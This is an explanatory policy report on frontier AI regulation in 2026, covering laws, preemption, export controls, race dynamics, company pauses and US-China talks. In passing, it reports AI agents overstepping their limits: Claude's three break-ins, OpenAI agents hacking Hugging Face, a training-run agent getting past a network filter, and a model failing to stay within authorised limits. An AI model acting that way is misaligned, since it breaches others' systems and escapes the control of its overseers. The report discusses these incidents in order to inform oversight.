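Lawmakers can choose a trigger that covers future models automatically. The FRONTIER Act would apply to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. A company can calculate this figure before training starts, and nobody has to decide whether the model is dangerous. But a fixed threshold becomes less useful as training gets more efficient, and training Kimi K2.5 already took only about a seventeenth of that amount. A trigger based on capability, such as being able to carry out a cyberattack unaided, would stay useful for longer, but somebody has to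 test for it, and the results usually come after the model exists. Some laws also use revenue, which exempts small firms but could miss a well-funded start-up with no customers.

Legislators can also let an agency update the details. Under the FRONTIER Act, an under secretary of commerce would write the minimum requirements for companies' safety plans and could adjust the thresholds by regulation (Restrepo, 2026, *The FRONTIER Act Explained*). The European Commission can change the compute threshold in the EU's AI Act. California's SB 53 delegates less. The state's technology department only recommends new definitions each year, and the legislature decides whether to adopt them. An agency can usually act faster than a legislature, but it has to consult the public and defend its decisions in court. It also needs staff who can tell when a threshold is obsolete.

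Mandatory incident reporting requires less foresight, because the government learns about problems nobody predicted. The June draft gave developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). But a company can report only what it notices, so no deadline would have made Anthropic report Claude's three break-ins sooner.

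The definition of an incident matters as much as the deadline. The June draft defined a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage. The Hugging Face break-in caused no harm on that scale, so a rule that required reports only of actual disasters that large would not have covered it, even though legislators learned a good deal from it about what agents can do.

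A rule can also take effect only once a model passes a test, as Winter and Bullock suggest. AI companies tried this before governments did. In September 2023, Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy, promising stronger safeguards once a model showed certain dangerous abilities, and other leading companies followed with their own versions. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that Anthropic had promised to define its fourth level of safeguards, including tests to warn that a model was getting close, by the time a model needed the third. When Anthropic released Claude 4 Opus under the third level in May 2025, the policy had general thresholds for the fourth level but not the detailed warning tests. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that it had revised the system in 2024.

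The revision may have been sensible, but a company that sets its own threshold can change it when it becomes inconvenient. The question came up again in November. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom Zvi quotes, thinks Anthropic seems to have already crossed its current policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. McCandlish has promised a report on where the company stands. If the same threshold were in a statute, a public official would decide whether Anthropic had crossed it, and the company could not change the threshold alone.

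### The laws and bills

By December 2026, the EU and several American states had passed laws on frontier models, but Congress had not. The table sets out three of these laws and the leading federal bill.

| | Trigger | Main duties | Enforcement | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | All general-purpose models, with extra duties above 10²⁵ operations | Documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of training data; above the threshold, also risk assessment, testing, security and incident reports | European Commission; fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties since August 2025, Commission's enforcement powers since August 2026 |
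| California, SB 53 | Models above 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties for developers whose revenue exceeds $500 million | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents, protect whistleblowers | State attorney general; up to $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | The largest frontier developers | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours | State attorney general; up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones | Takes effect in January 2027 |
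| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 | Models above 10²⁶ operations, with duties that rise with the developer's size | Publish a safety framework, report incidents; the very largest developers must also hire licensed verifiers | Commerce Department, which could suspend a model by emergency order | Introduced in July 2026, not passed |

The EU has the broadest law and the strongest penalties. The Commission can also apply the extra duties to a model below the threshold if it judges the model to be as capable as those above it, and it can order a company to withdraw a model from the market. But the Commission's first proposal, in April 2021, had no rules for general-purpose models. Legislators added them during the negotiations, and the Commission's powers to enforce them began more than five years after the proposal. If METR's time horizon doubled every seven months over that period, it grew more than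 500-fold.

The California and New York laws rely mainly on what companies publish and report about themselves. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) describes two other state laws that add outside checks. Illinois's SB 315 will soon require frontier developers to hire independent auditors. Under SB 813, California will soon start designating and overseeing the private organisations that verify AI risks. The state's role matters because an auditor that depends on a developer for business has a reason to be lenient.

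Fines under the state laws are small for companies of this size. A $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of the revenue of a developer in California's top tier, whereas the EU's 3% fine grows with the company's revenue. The June draft in Congress proposed higher penalties than the state laws, up to $1 million per day for each violation.

The emergency order may be the FRONTIER Act's most important provision. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The order could cover development and internal use as well as deployment, so it could have applied to the models that attacked Hugging Face.

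The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, S. 5493, which Sanders and Casar introduced in September, would forbid the release of superintelligence and pause advanced development until a federal agency exists to protect the public from AI risks. Its criteria for superintelligence include the ability to speed up AI research, to enter secured systems without permission, and to keep running when a human tries to shut it down. The ban's scope depends on whether a model has to meet all the criteria or only one. If one were enough, the ban could cover models that companies already have, since OpenAI's agents entered secured systems in July and Anthropic's models already appear to speed up research.

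Other bills would rely on the courts. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have proposed the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would make the developers and operators of AI agents liable when the agents hack someone. Judges could apply such a law to agents that do not exist yet, so it would stay relevant as AI changes, but victims could sue only after they had been harmed.

### The dispute over state laws

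The most heated argument about these bills is over preemption, where a federal law overrides state laws on the same matter. Supporters want one set of rules for the whole country. Representative Erin Houchin, a Republican who backed the June draft, said "a patchwork of fifty different state laws" would make the United States fall behind China, according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. State legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131, according to CCIA, a technology trade group. CCIA also estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that this figure rests on the group's own assumptions.

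Opponents include the AFL-CIO, the largest American trade union federation, and several AI safety groups. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026) that the June draft would turn a floor for state law into a federal ceiling. States have moved faster than Congress on frontier AI, so a ceiling would stop them from responding and leave updates to Congress. But with fifty sets of rules, a developer's safety staff could spend a lot of time on conflicting paperwork that doesn't improve safety.

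Earlier attempts at preemption, which the industry supported, failed in Congress. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, and an attempt to put preemption in the annual defence bill also failed. In December 2025, Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws and withheld some broadband money from states whose laws were "onerous". The narrower June draft would have blocked state laws on how developers build models, but not laws on how people use them, and the block would have expired after three years.

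The draft's audit and transparency rules would have expired at the same time, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). An expiry date is another way to keep a law current, since it makes legislators revisit it. But if they could not agree on a renewal, the federal rules would disappear, and states would need time to replace them.

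As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would have barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning risk transparency, audits and incident reports. On 19 November, Trahan released a summary of a revised version with "floor preemption", which would preserve state laws that protect people more than the federal law does. States could still respond to new problems, but companies would still face much of the patchwork of state laws they wanted to end.

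### What the laws have changed so far

A law can be in force without changing what companies do. New York's law has not taken effect yet, and the Commission has had its enforcement powers for only four months. California's SB 53 has been in effect for almost a year, but its influence is hard to separate from what developers were already doing. Anthropic published its first safety framework more than two years before California required one, and other leading companies soon did the same. A framework published in 2026 is therefore weak evidence that the law works. A company delaying a release or adding a safeguard only because the law required it would be much stronger evidence.

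The published documents are also not always reliable. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that it did not adequately support its own conclusion, partly because a staff survey in it provided little evidence about the overall risk. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR later found that another risk report, from August, "overall understates the level of acceleration".

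METR could make the second criticism because Anthropic had invited it to see a private version of the report and other internal data. An official with only the public version would have struggled to find the problem. A duty to publish is therefore more useful if someone independent can compare the document with the company's records. The June draft would have provided for this through audits every six months, with full access to a company's records, staff and systems.

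Companies also change their conduct for reasons other than law. OpenAI says its researchers' recorded work on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September 2026, and that growth sped up after the Hugging Face incident, which it identifies as the turning point.

### The export controls of June 2026

The American government showed in June how fast it can act when it already has the legal power. Commerce Department officials, citing national security, used their power over exports to make Anthropic suspend access to its latest models. The White House also reportedly urged OpenAI to restrict its next release. Ramzanali and Lenhart write that officials lifted both restrictions within weeks, after informal negotiations.

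This is good evidence against the claim that governments are always too slow. Officials did not need a new law, and a company that runs its models on its own servers can cut off access almost at once. Even on the faster trend, METR's time horizon grows only about 4% a week. But the order only limited access to finished models, and that limit would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face a month later.

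The legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman call this kind of action "presidential regulation". They argue that it is less transparent, accountable and stable than a statute or the ordinary work of an agency. When a bargain is private, the companies' competitors and customers can learn little from it about what the government will allow next time, and the next president may want something else.

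The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects more fundamentally that the president can take a model off the market without meeting any set threshold, publishing reasons or offering an appeal. Emil Michael, vice chair of a White House task force on superintelligence, has said the government would probably use export controls again on a company that did not "cooperate". Cato worries that a president could use the same power to punish a company whose models he considered too "woke". It also argues that a company cannot ask a court to examine reasons the government never published. The company could presumably still sue on constitutional grounds, but it would be harder to win without knowing what it was accused of.

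Cato objects to unlimited discretion, so its objection is weaker against an emergency power with limits written into law. The FRONTIER Act's emergency order would have such a limit, because the Secretary of Commerce would first have to find an imminent catastrophic risk. That standard is vague, but a judge could test the decision against it, and it would not cover a dispute about a model's political opinions. Congress could also require published reasons and a quick appeal without delaying the first order.

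### Gaps left by older laws

Ramzanali and Lenhart see the use of export controls on AI models as part of a longer pattern of governments relying on laws written earlier for other purposes and industries. They say this builds up "regulatory debt," by analogy with the "technical debt" that programmers build up when they take shortcuts to meet a deadline and later have to spend more and more time working around them.

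Their main example is privacy. In 1973, a federal advisory committee recommended banning secret databases and letting people see and correct their own records. Congress applied these principles only to federal agencies, in the Privacy Act of 1974. For private companies, it passed narrow laws, often after a scandal. In 1988, for instance, it protected video rental records after a reporter obtained a Supreme Court nominee's. When companies began to collect data on the internet in the 1990s, the Federal Trade Commission had to rely on its general power over unfair or deceptive practices. AI developers now train their models on data from these lightly regulated markets and sell the models through the same large companies' clouds and app stores.

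Ramzanali and Lenhart argue that new AI rules rely on a regulator that does not exist. Their example is proposals to copy FINRA, the body through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. FINRA enforces nearly a century of securities law under the supervision of a government agency, the SEC, but an AI version would have neither a comparable body of law nor a supervisor. They therefore want Congress to create an expert agency responsible for safety testing, competition and data protection.

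Some of these gaps matter more than others for frontier AI. A better privacy law would not have kept OpenAI's agents out of Hugging Face. The lack of an expert regulator is more serious, because adjustable thresholds, incident reports and emergency orders all depend on officials who understand the technology. But a new agency with such a wide remit would take years to set up, and disputes over competition or privacy could delay the parts that deal with safety. Ramzanali and Lenhart themselves accept that laws for just a few frontier companies may be necessary now. Congress could pass such a law first, give the work to the Commerce Department's existing testing centre, CAISI, and move it to a new agency later.

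## Whether companies and rival governments will accept limits

A law limits AI only if legislators pass it and developers obey it. Many people expect neither to happen, because they think AI companies and governments are in a race that anyone who slows down will lose.

### The race argument

The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

- Whoever has the most capable AI gains a large advantage over everyone else.
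- Limits slow down whoever accepts them.
- A rival may go ahead anyway, and nobody can stop it.
- Falling behind is worse than any harm that going ahead might do.
- Therefore everyone does better by going ahead, whatever the others do.

Game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on other people's choices, shows how this works. In the table, A and B are two companies or two states. Each cell gives A's payoff, then B's. The numbers are invented, and higher is better.

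| | B accepts limits | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A accepts limits** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Two rivals, A and B, each choose whether to race or accept limits, and a higher number means a better outcome. If B accepts limits, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by accepting them too. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by accepting limits. A therefore races in either case, and so does B. Both end up with 2, although both would have had 3 if they had accepted limits. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Promising to accept limits doesn't help, because each side would gain by breaking its promise even if it knew the other would keep its own.

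An authority above both players could solve the problem by fining anyone who races. In this example, any fine above 1 is enough. The US government is such an authority for American companies, but there is none above the United States and China.

### When an uncontrolled system harms both sides

The fourth premise is the most doubtful. Suppose that racing may produce a system nobody can control, and that such a system would harm both sides equally, whoever built it. Call the expected harm h and subtract it from both payoffs wherever at least one side races. If h is 2, the table becomes:

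| | B accepts limits | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A accepts limits** | 3, 3 | −1, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

A's best choice now depends on B. If B accepts limits, A gets 3 by doing the same and 2 by racing. If B races, A still does slightly better by racing too, because if it held back alone it would both suffer the harm and fall behind. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. Both sides want the same outcome, but each will choose it only if it trusts the other to do the same.

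The amount of trust they need is easy to calculate. If q is the probability that B keeps to the limits, A can expect:

accepting limits = 3q + (1 − h)(1 − q)

racing = (4 − h)q + (2 − h)(1 − q)

The first is larger when q × h is greater than 1. If h is 2, A needs to think B is more than 50% likely to comply. If h is 10, A needs to think B is only more than 10% likely to comply. Verification raises q. If A can check what B is doing, A has less reason to fear cheating and B has less to gain from it.

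But if A believes h is below 1, it will race even if it is sure B will comply. Inspectors cannot settle a disagreement about h, because it is about how dangerous AI is. Trump's description of the industry's warnings as a hoax implies that he thinks h is very low.

Real situations are also more complicated than two players making one choice. If a company has five rivals and each is 90% likely to comply, the chance that all five will is only 59%. On the other hand, two reckless developers may be more dangerous than one. If A would raise the expected harm by more than 1 by joining the race, A should hold back even if B doesn't.

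### Whether slowing down hands the lead to China

In American politics, the rival government is usually China. Senator Ted Cruz said in 2025 that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". OpenAI warned the government that year that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030". In 2023 even Amodei told Congress that an American pause would hand power to adversaries with different values.

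The legal scholar Gilad Abiri quotes all three in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). He calls their reasoning the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country has to give up safety oversight to win the AI race. He argues that it rests on three false promises: that the winner's lead will last, that deregulation speeds up innovation, and that it improves national security.

On the first, Abiri points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. It makes little sense to give up safety for a lead that will soon vanish, but even a short pause could lose such a lead. The main question is whether a company or state could make a lead of a few months permanent, for example by using AI to speed up its own research. Abiri replies that the winner of such a race would be unable to control what it had built. If he is right, h is high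 and winning is worth little, but he is more certain of this than anyone can justify.

On innovation, he exaggerates when he claims that environmental standards "created Tesla and BYD". A review of the research that he cites concludes more modestly that environmental rules generally have small effects on competitiveness. This is enough to defend audits and incident reports, which need not slow a developer much, but it doesn't help the case for restraint, because restraint is meant to slow developers down.

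His argument about security is more convincing, because much of it holds no matter what China does. If laboratories that make DNA to order have to screen for dangerous sequences, Americans are safer from an engineered disease no matter who has the best AI, and deregulation would remove that protection.

China also regulates AI while racing to develop it. In July 2023, its government dropped a plan to license all generative AI services in advance, but kept security assessments, algorithm registration and strict content rules. Abiri sees this as a Chinese version of the Regulation Sacrifice, though he concedes that outsiders have to infer Beijing's motives from public statements. China's rules mostly cover the content models produce for the public, so they are weak evidence that it would accept a limit on training.

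An American lead is worth even less if others can steal the models behind it. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the *80,000 Hours* podcast, thinks it "entirely possible" that the Chinese government is already taking model weights from American companies, though he offers no proof. If it is, American companies that race ahead are also speeding up China, and better security would do more to protect the American lead than avoiding regulation would.

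### What companies have done when they could have raced

The race argument, that no company will stop while its competitors continue, has exceptions. OpenAI stopped more than once in 2026. After the Hugging Face incident, it imposed a two-week halt on the reward-based training that prepares its newest models for release. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its own *Path to Astra*. In September, an agent in a training run got past a network filter, and the company announced a broader pause for its most capable models until it had better safeguards. Reuters then relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

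Anthropic wrote in August that it had stopped external tests of its models' hacking skills and had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

Investors don't seem to have punished OpenAI for this. Axios reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) that in late September the company was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, also said it would delay going public until it could "make confident safety decisions". But the same day, the New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal warnings months before its models began hacking outside systems.

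The summer pauses lasted only weeks, and each company decided when to resume. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra six days after it restarted its largest run. A company whose agents have just escaped also has selfish reasons to stop, since another escape could bring lawsuits or drive away customers. The pauses are therefore better evidence that companies will stop to deal with their own problems than that they will stop for a danger everyone shares.

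Some people inside the industry want more than this. Employees called for a slower pace in a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", and so did Amodei in his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Anthropic promised to take the essay's first step, letting outside evaluators work inside the company, without waiting for anyone else. Altman promised that OpenAI would match it. Trust might grow this way in a stag hunt, with one side taking a small risk and the other following. But admitting evaluators is a much smaller concession than slowing down, and the slowdown Amodei wants depends on other companies and states.

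Ten days after the essay, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. A company that would accept limits along with everyone else can still have good reason to race until the others agree, so critics who call the release hypocritical may be wrong. But a company with no intention of slowing down would also race.

### Why companies find it hard to stop

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that under the new policy, the company would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic often warns about the dangers of AI, but this policy is close to the race argument that a company should not pause while its rivals continue.

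Companies have also lobbied for lighter rules. Abiri quotes 2025 submissions to the government in which OpenAI and Google both wanted federal rules to replace state laws on frontier models, and OpenAI proposed a voluntary partnership with the government. By November 2026, Wiblin described the companies as "begging" for time to make their models safe. They may sincerely want a limit that binds everyone and still oppose one that binds only them. Support for a specific, enforceable bill would be better evidence of this than general statements.

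Contracts for computing power are a further obstacle. Anthropic expected to spend at least $518 billion on infrastructure over a decade, according to a Reuters report on a confidential draft of its share prospectus, carried by CNA as *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*. About 80% of that spending was non-cancellable or payable regardless of use.

| Partner | Amount (billions of dollars) | Can Anthropic get out? |
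|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | 161.2 | Largely not |
| Google | 111.1 | No, it owes any shortfall |
| Amazon | 110 | No, on similar terms |
| xAI | Up to 84.5 | Largely, with 90 days' notice |
| Microsoft | 31.4 | Only if Microsoft seriously breaches the contract |
| AMD | More than 20 | Not stated |

The four deals that Anthropic can hardly escape total about $414 billion, or $41 billion a year if spread evenly over ten years. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, a rate of about $33 billion a year, though it had grown 14-fold from a year earlier. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* notes that the public version of the prospectus, filed in October, leaves out the total. MarketWatch's later estimate of up to $807 billion includes spending that Anthropic may never make, so it is not comparable with the Reuters figure.

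An opinion piece in Common Dreams argues that these commitments create a strong incentive against any pause, even one the company's own safety researchers recommend. That is true of a complete shutdown, in which Anthropic would owe the money and earn nothing. But if Anthropic paused only training, it could still use the chips to serve existing models or do safety research. It would lose income mainly if customers left for a competitor's newer model, which would not exist if every company paused together. The contracts therefore make it much harder for Anthropic to pause alone than to join a common pause.

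At Anthropic, shareholders may be less of an obstacle to limits than usual. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic's IPO filings*, the company's seven co-founders would together control 50.1% of the votes on key matters, so outside investors could not easily force them to speed up or slow down.

### The White House accord

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Trump's preferred name for AI. He called the accord "morally binding", but it is legally a voluntary agreement, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

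Business Standard's *US AI accord* sets out the four layers of control that the companies agreed to:

1. Technical controls inside the company. Staff monitor each model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, particularly in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and make sure that it doesn't break into other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether these controls work and gets problems fixed.
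3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who checks the same things.
4. An independent committee of the company's board, which receives the reports from both and has to see that the company acts on them.

These arrangements are sensible. They would give a safety researcher with a worrying result a route to the board that doesn't depend on the chief executive, and an outside auditor might have found Anthropic's three break-ins sooner. But the government doesn't appoint the auditor, and the companies haven't agreed on a shared way of testing. They have promised only to meet regularly and work out common standards.

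The accord also does little to end a race. It doesn't limit how fast companies may develop their models or penalize those that break it. A company that complies can't see whether the others do, because each auditor reports to the board of the company it audits. The signatories could easily improve this by choosing one auditor for all six and letting it publish whether each had complied.

The participants disagreed about what they had achieved. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, treated the matter as settled, according to Basu. The text refers vaguely to future "laws or regulations", so it doesn't rule out stricter rules later.

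### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, met in Washington in late September and agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes these terms from the White House fact sheet. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) shows that China's government published almost the same text, but with "AI" where the White House had written "super intelligence".

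An incident channel could be valuable even if neither side accepts any limits. Hugging Face disclosed the July break-in five days before OpenAI announced that its own agents were responsible. If the victim had been a Chinese power company, Chinese officials might have spent those days wondering whether the United States was attacking them. A phone call could have reduced the danger. But the White House gave no starting date for the channel, and InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) adds that the two governments have not said which incidents would justify using it or what information they would share.

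Trump offered no restraint, saying after the summit, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." He and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, China. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi wanted the technology to remain under human control.

A day later, Trump changed his tone and told reporters in Washington that super intelligence might be "too super", so he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails". He did not explain what the guardrails would be, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

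The closest the United States and China have come to a specific limit is on military AI. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions by itself (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)). Chinese state media reported more generally that Xi called for cooperation on safety risks and for AI to stay under human control (Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026)). Neither government has said how such an understanding would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). Compliance would be very hard to check, since a weapon that requires a human order can look identical to one that doesn't.

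These statements are some evidence that rival states can be willing to discuss limits, but as of early December they did not show that either state had accepted any. Xi's position is also easier to take than Trump's, because a country that is behind gives up less by calling for common limits. Relations were also strained. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department had restricted Chinese companies' access to rented chips, and Beijing was threatening countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*.

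### The precedent of START

Governments that distrust each other have accepted inspections before. The United States and the Soviet Union signed START, the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, in 1991. Under its successor with Russia, New START, each side could make up to 18 on-site inspections a year. On some visits, inspectors picked a missile and counted the warheads on it. The hosts could cover the warheads, so the inspectors learnt how many there were without seeing how they worked.

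An AI agreement would need a similar way to confirm how much computing a data centre uses for training without revealing the weights or the customers' data. The obvious places to check are chip factories and large data centres, as in Barnett's plan. START is a good precedent for counting chips but a poor one for proving that a model no longer exists, because a model is a file that can be copied, unlike a large object such as a missile.

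The treaties also show how long this can take. Negotiators began work on START in 1982, but the treaty wasn't signed until 1991 and came into force only in 1994. New START, which came into force in 2011, took about a year to negotiate, partly because both sides already had inspectors, definitions and procedures. AI negotiators starting from nothing would probably miss a deadline of one or two years. Officials could save a lot of that time by developing inspection methods now, before their leaders agree on any limit.

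Inspections also depend on politics. They stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026. Even so, for about a decade each side had much better information about the other's arsenal than it could have collected with satellites and spies alone.

### Voters and the new Congress

Lau and colleagues reported on 1 December that Democrats won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173 in the 3 November midterm elections, and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. They also reported an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate.

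That result is hard to interpret because it combines two issues. A voter angry about a noisy data centre nearby could give the same answer as one who feared an AI takeover. Wiblin thinks AI was perhaps the fourth or fifth biggest reason for the swing to the Democrats. His ranking is compatible with the result, since several issues can weigh heavily on the same voter.

When pollsters ask directly about AI, a clear majority favors caution. In the AP-NORC poll, 64% said AI was developing "too fast", close to the 67% that Wiblin cites. He adds that only 2% thought progress was too slow. He also reports that four in five Americans, including almost 80% of Republicans, want the government to keep AI safety rules "even if it slows down development". He does not name the pollsters. Because the wording mentions a downside, the answer tells us more than simple approval of safety would, but slower development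 is a vague downside. Support might be lower if the question mentioned losing a job, a medicine or the lead over China.

A bill can have public support and still fail. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, which lets a minority block a vote. If Trump vetoes a bill, Congress can override him only with a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

| Step | Votes needed | Republicans needed if every Democrat votes yes |
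|---|---|---|
| Overcome a filibuster in the Senate | 60 of 100 | 4 of 44 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 of 435 | 31 of at least 173 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 of 100 | 11 of 44 |

An override would therefore need the support of about 18% of House Republicans and a quarter of Republican senators. Wiblin expects that support to be hard to get for strong rules, although he counts Hawley and two other Republican senators among the leaders of the push for action. A formal treaty with China would also need two-thirds of the Senate, even if Trump had negotiated it.

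Congress has other options that don't require an override. Wiblin suggests starting with measures popular in both parties, such as making companies protect their model weights from theft. Members could also attach provisions to bills that a president would find hard to veto, like the annual defence bill, and senators could refuse to confirm officials whose views on AI they reject. Either chamber can also hold hearings and make company staff testify under oath on matters such as which models the companies are training, how much compute they use and whether they have left embarrassing safety test results unpublished.

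Hearings could change the AI race by informing legislators, though they would not limit anything directly. If legislators learned that one company's safeguards were much weaker than its rivals', they would know what a rule should target. The case for a law binding every company would be stronger if hearings showed that all of them wanted to slow down but each was waiting for the others.

The Democrats have not yet settled how they will organise this work. Lau and colleagues report that some incoming committee leaders oppose a special House panel on AI because it would take over part of their jurisdiction. Meanwhile, more than two dozen House members from both parties have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. It plans to help write bills and, when an AI system malfunctions, to investigate quickly and advise Congress. State governments may act sooner, since Democrats also took full control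 of six more of them.

The election also made Trump's promises less certain. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* quotes the economist Guo Shan, who thinks Trump now has less room to deliver what he promises Beijing. This may matter less for AI guardrails than for chip sales, because many Democrats already want limits on AI.

### Whether it will take a disaster

Some people who want strong rules think only a disaster will produce them. Hinton, who has predicted a "Chernobyl" for AI, has also compared such a shock to the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. That comparison is more hopeful because Three Mile Island did far less harm, yet it still changed the industry. By the end of that year, American nuclear companies had set up an institute to inspect one another's plants, because they understood that another accident anywhere would turn the public against all of them. The AI companies' accord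 is similar but has no common inspector.

The United States also had a nuclear regulator before the accident, with engineers on staff and the legal power to close a plant. Much of what the regulator did afterwards relied on its existing authority. In December 2026, no American agency had comparable authority over frontier AI, so an AI accident of the same size might lead to less regulatory action.

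Some action came in 2026 without a disaster. Pauses, the accord and the US-China incident channel all followed within about ten weeks of the Hugging Face incident, which killed nobody and did limited damage, though these steps were voluntary or limited. Wiblin believes that the incident, together with the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who warned that AI could kill everyone, did more than anything else to build support in Congress. He guesses that changing Trump's mind or winning enough Republican votes for an override will take a shock at least as great. The vote counts make this plausible, though an election or a change of president could have the same effect.

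Even a shock would not necessarily lead to restraint. If people blamed an AI accident on a careless laboratory, they would probably demand limits. If they blamed it on China, they might conclude that America had to race harder. In the second table's terms, the first reaction raises people's estimate of h, and the second lowers their estimate of q.

No one can choose how large the disaster will be, either. Wiblin's examples range from another break-in, this time affecting services that ordinary people use, to a pandemic caused by AI.

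Wiblin advises people to work on policy now and also prepare for the period after a shock. If the willingness to act may soon be 10 or 100 times greater, he argues, people should draft excellent laws while they still have time to think. He expects the politics after a shock to be angrier and less technical, with many legislators who know little about AI and a public that may want to punish the companies. He thinks campaigners will rally around a simple slogan such as "ban superintelligence".

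Drafters could decide before a shock what such a ban would cover, who would enforce it and how it would end. Sanders and Casar's bill, for example, leaves it unclear whether its ban would cover models that companies already have. Legislators can settle a question like that over several months of hearings, but they would probably get it wrong in the week after a catastrophe.

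## What research on trustworthy AI can and cannot yet do

A law requiring companies to make their models safe will achieve little if nobody knows how to do so or how to check. By late 2026, researchers could reduce many kinds of bad behaviour that they knew how to measure, and they could catch some of what remained. But they could not guarantee how a frontier model would behave, and they kept finding failures that their tests had missed.

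### What "trustworthy" means

One widely used definition comes from a group of experts who advised the European Commission. Under the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), an AI system has to be lawful, ethical and robust, and it has to meet seven requirements:

- People can oversee it and still make their own decisions.
- It is accurate and secure, with a fallback plan if something goes wrong.
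- It protects privacy and handles data properly.
- People can trace its decisions and know that they are dealing with an AI.
- It does not discriminate unfairly, and disabled people can use it.
- It benefits society and the environment, including future generations.
- Someone is responsible for what it does, and the people it harms can seek redress.

NIST, the American standards agency, gives a similar list in *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023): reliability, safety, security, resilience, accountability, transparency, understandable decisions, privacy, and fairness. NIST treats reliability as the basis for the others, since people have little reason to trust a system that keeps giving wrong answers.

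AI safety is usually a narrower field. Its researchers try to keep AI from causing serious harm through accidents, misuse or loss of human control, so they spend less time on matters such as access for disabled users. But the boundary between the fields isn't fixed. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda that more than 100 experts from 11 countries discussed that April, uses "safe" to mean trustworthy, reliable and secure.

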